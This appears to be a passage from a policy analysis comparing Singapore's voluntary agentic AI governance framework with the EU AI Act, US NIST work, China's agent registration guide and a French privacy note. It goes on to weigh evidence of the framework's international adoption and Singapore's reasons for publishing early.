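The EU has binding law on AI but no separate regime for agents. Its AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its duties apply to high-risk ones. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a paper on verifying agents, explains that the Act's articles on human oversight and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity apply to agents in high-risk areas.

The EU AI Act would normally classify a recruitment agent like Workday's as high-risk, because that category includes software that filters job applications. The retailer's refund agent probably would not be classified that way. Singapore's framework covers both agents, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

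In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. A related paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre starts from the problem that companies commonly give agents generic service accounts, which are logins meant for ordinary software. If a company's refund and marketing agents share an account, the payment log won't show which one sent the money. IMDA's advice to give each agent its own identity addresses the same problem.

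China's internet regulator goes further than IMDA on agent identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the regulator's implementation guide on agents calls for a central registration platform, where users could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. IMDA asks each organisation to keep its own register, and Singapore's government has not committed to a national register. In China, a standards committee is also developing a series of national standards.

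European data protection authorities have approached agents through privacy law. On 20 July 2026, France's data protection authority, CNIL, and its AI and Digital Council published a joint note on agents. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the note discusses where the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, might be hard to apply and which measures could help. It doesn't set definitive expectations or announce further guidance. The blog also reports that the UK and Spanish authorities have commented on agents.

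The table compares the main points. A dash marks a subject that these accounts of the US, Chinese and French documents don't mention.

| Subject | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act | French note and the GDPR | US work at NIST | Chinese guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who it addresses | Organisations that deploy agents | Mainly providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Organisations whose agents process personal data | Organisations adopting agents | Developers and deployers of agents |
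| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, with duties phased in | The note is exploratory; the GDPR is binding | Voluntary | Official implementation guide |
| Human oversight | Approval at checkpoints | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | Limits on significant decisions made solely by software | – | – |
| Identity | A unique identity for each agent, tied to a person or department | No rule specific to agents | – | How to identify, authenticate and authorise agents | Central registration platform |
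| Testing | Whole workflows, before and after launch | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Impact assessments for high-risk processing | – | Compliance certificates on the platform |
| Incident reporting | Inside the organisation; data protection law separately covers some breaches | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, to the authorities | Certain data breaches, to the authorities | – | – |

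Singapore gives the most detailed advice on running an agent day to day, such as when to ask for approval and how to test a chain of tool calls. The EU's requirements are less detailed, but it can enforce them. A company that operates in both places could use IMDA's checkpoints as one way to meet the EU AI Act's oversight requirement, though following the framework wouldn't prove compliance.

Verifying an agent's identity wouldn't be enough either. *Trust Without Trusting* points out that the Act makes the party relying on the agent responsible for oversight, not the protocol that verifies it. An employer using a recruitment agent must still have someone able to oversee its work, even if the agent has a perfect digital identity.

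Singapore's position on incident reporting is less consistent. On 24 September 2026, Tan Kiat How told a business forum that countries should agree on reporting incidents and sharing information to learn from serious failures (Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Two weeks later, when an MP asked whether AI developers had to report incidents promptly, Tan did not point to any such duty. An international agreement would be more useful if companies had to report incidents to their own governments, because governments can share only what they know.

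### Citation and adoption

K&L Gates' *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* states that the framework "shapes global norms" but gives no example. The evidence for this so far consists mostly of citations.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* quotes IMDA on agent identity and finds that governments are increasingly converging on it as a basic requirement. This suggests that the framework is relevant, but it is weak evidence that the framework influenced other governments. The document carries Singapore's name, so it was always likely to cite Singapore's framework. NIST started its initiative only weeks after Version 1.0, and governments could have reached the same requirement independently, because tracing an agent's payments requires the agent to have an identity.

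Researchers cite the framework too, though not always accurately. *Trust Without Trusting* says the framework "requires" each agent to carry a verifiable digital identity, but IMDA only recommends this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, discusses it as a set of practices for government agencies, although IMDA addresses companies as well. Neither citation shows that anyone has changed how they use agents.

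The companies in the case studies use the practices that IMDA recommends, but some of them started before the framework existed. Google and the Singaporean agencies began testing computer-use agents in August 2025, GovTech released its first coding assistants that October, and Bank of Singapore described its report-writing tool that year. In these cases, the companies probably influenced IMDA more than the reverse. A company's account of what it changed after reading the advice would be clearer evidence of adoption, for example if it replaced a written limit on payments with one built into the payment tool.

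A Microsoft roadshow in Singapore in January featured security leaders from Microsoft and the security company Armor. FutureCIO's headline, *ASEAN leaders convene to operationalise Singapore's new Model AI Governance Framework*, makes the event sound more official than it was. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents and contributed to Version 1.5 of the framework. The roadshow shows that suppliers see a market in the framework, but it is not evidence that governments in the region have adopted it.

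The most likely route to adoption abroad is through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). IMDA chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, set up in March 2024, and led the development of the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in February 2024 (IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*). The guide covers the same four areas as Singapore's 2020 framework, from internal governance to communication with stakeholders.

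The working group followed with a guide to generative AI in January 2025, less than eight months after Singapore published its own. If the pattern continues, an ASEAN guide to agents would come next, and Singapore will be well placed to propose one when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. Jasmin Lau told Parliament that Singapore plans to promote international standards and common tools for testing agents across the region, according to AsiaOne. Teo has also said that Singapore will seek to align the region's approaches to AI governance (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*).

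An ASEAN guide would be evidence of influence, but not of independent approval, because Singapore would have led the drafting. A better test would be whether companies in Indonesia or Vietnam then limited their agents' permissions.

Formal standards could spread the framework's ideas further. The ISO testing standard that Singapore is promoting covers generative AI in general rather than agents specifically. Lee reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working with MAS on common ways to identify agents across their payment networks. That work could matter more than the framework's text, because a merchant in another country might have to follow a network's rules to accept an agent's payment.

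### Why a small state publishes early

Singapore's market is too small to shape AI, and most of the models its companies use come from abroad. Officials argue that Singapore can still influence how companies use those models. At the launch, Teo said the aim was to shape system design before agent architectures become entrenched (Galvez (2026), in *Singapore positions itself as early mover on agentic AI governance at Davos*). A retailer can easily add a refund limit while building its agent, but may have to rebuild several connected systems to add one later.

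*Singapore solved the AI governance paralysis. Here's how*, an opinion piece in GovInsider, makes a similar argument for countries that are still building digital government services. It argues that planning for agents from the start costs far less than repairing a system afterwards, and that one badly deployed system that makes discriminatory decisions can set back digital transformation by years. The claim about cost is plausible for basics such as logs and separate identities for agents, but less convincing for detailed advice, which may be out of date before the system is finished.

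Siew quotes Teo as saying that Singapore "maintains sovereignty by setting standards and assessing compliance" while using the best technology from around the world. The agentic framework sets standards, but nobody checks whether deployers follow them. The accredited testing firms could eventually do some of this checking, but companies choose whether to hire them.

Tan Kiat How's argument is more openly commercial. At the September forum, he compared AI with finance, saying that Singapore became a financial centre because companies and investors from around the world could operate there with confidence, not because it had the largest domestic market. When an agent buys something, people need to know who authorised the purchase and who is responsible if it goes wrong. He called such questions "requirements for commerce".

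Singapore has taken the same approach to diplomacy. It joined more than 20 countries in backing a call for control of the most advanced AI models, and in September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries need common rules and testing standards (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026)). In negotiations over those rules and standards, Singapore can offer the advice and testing kits it has already published.

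Abhishek Kumar Singh of the security company Check Point, which is not on IMDA's list of contributors, accepts part of this case. In Business Today's *Singapore's AI Guardrails Must Evolve* (2026), he doubts that Singapore can shape global rules through its size but thinks it can do so through trust, technical credibility and practical implementation. He expects international coalitions to begin with voluntary frameworks and common approaches to testing, both of which Singapore has been producing.

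Sceptics can reply that voluntary rules earn trust only if companies follow them, and Tan's comparison with finance partly supports this objection. Investors trust Singapore's banks partly because MAS supervises them and can act against those that break the law. A foreign customer dealing with a Singaporean retailer's AI agent has no similar assurance that the retailer has followed IMDA's advice.
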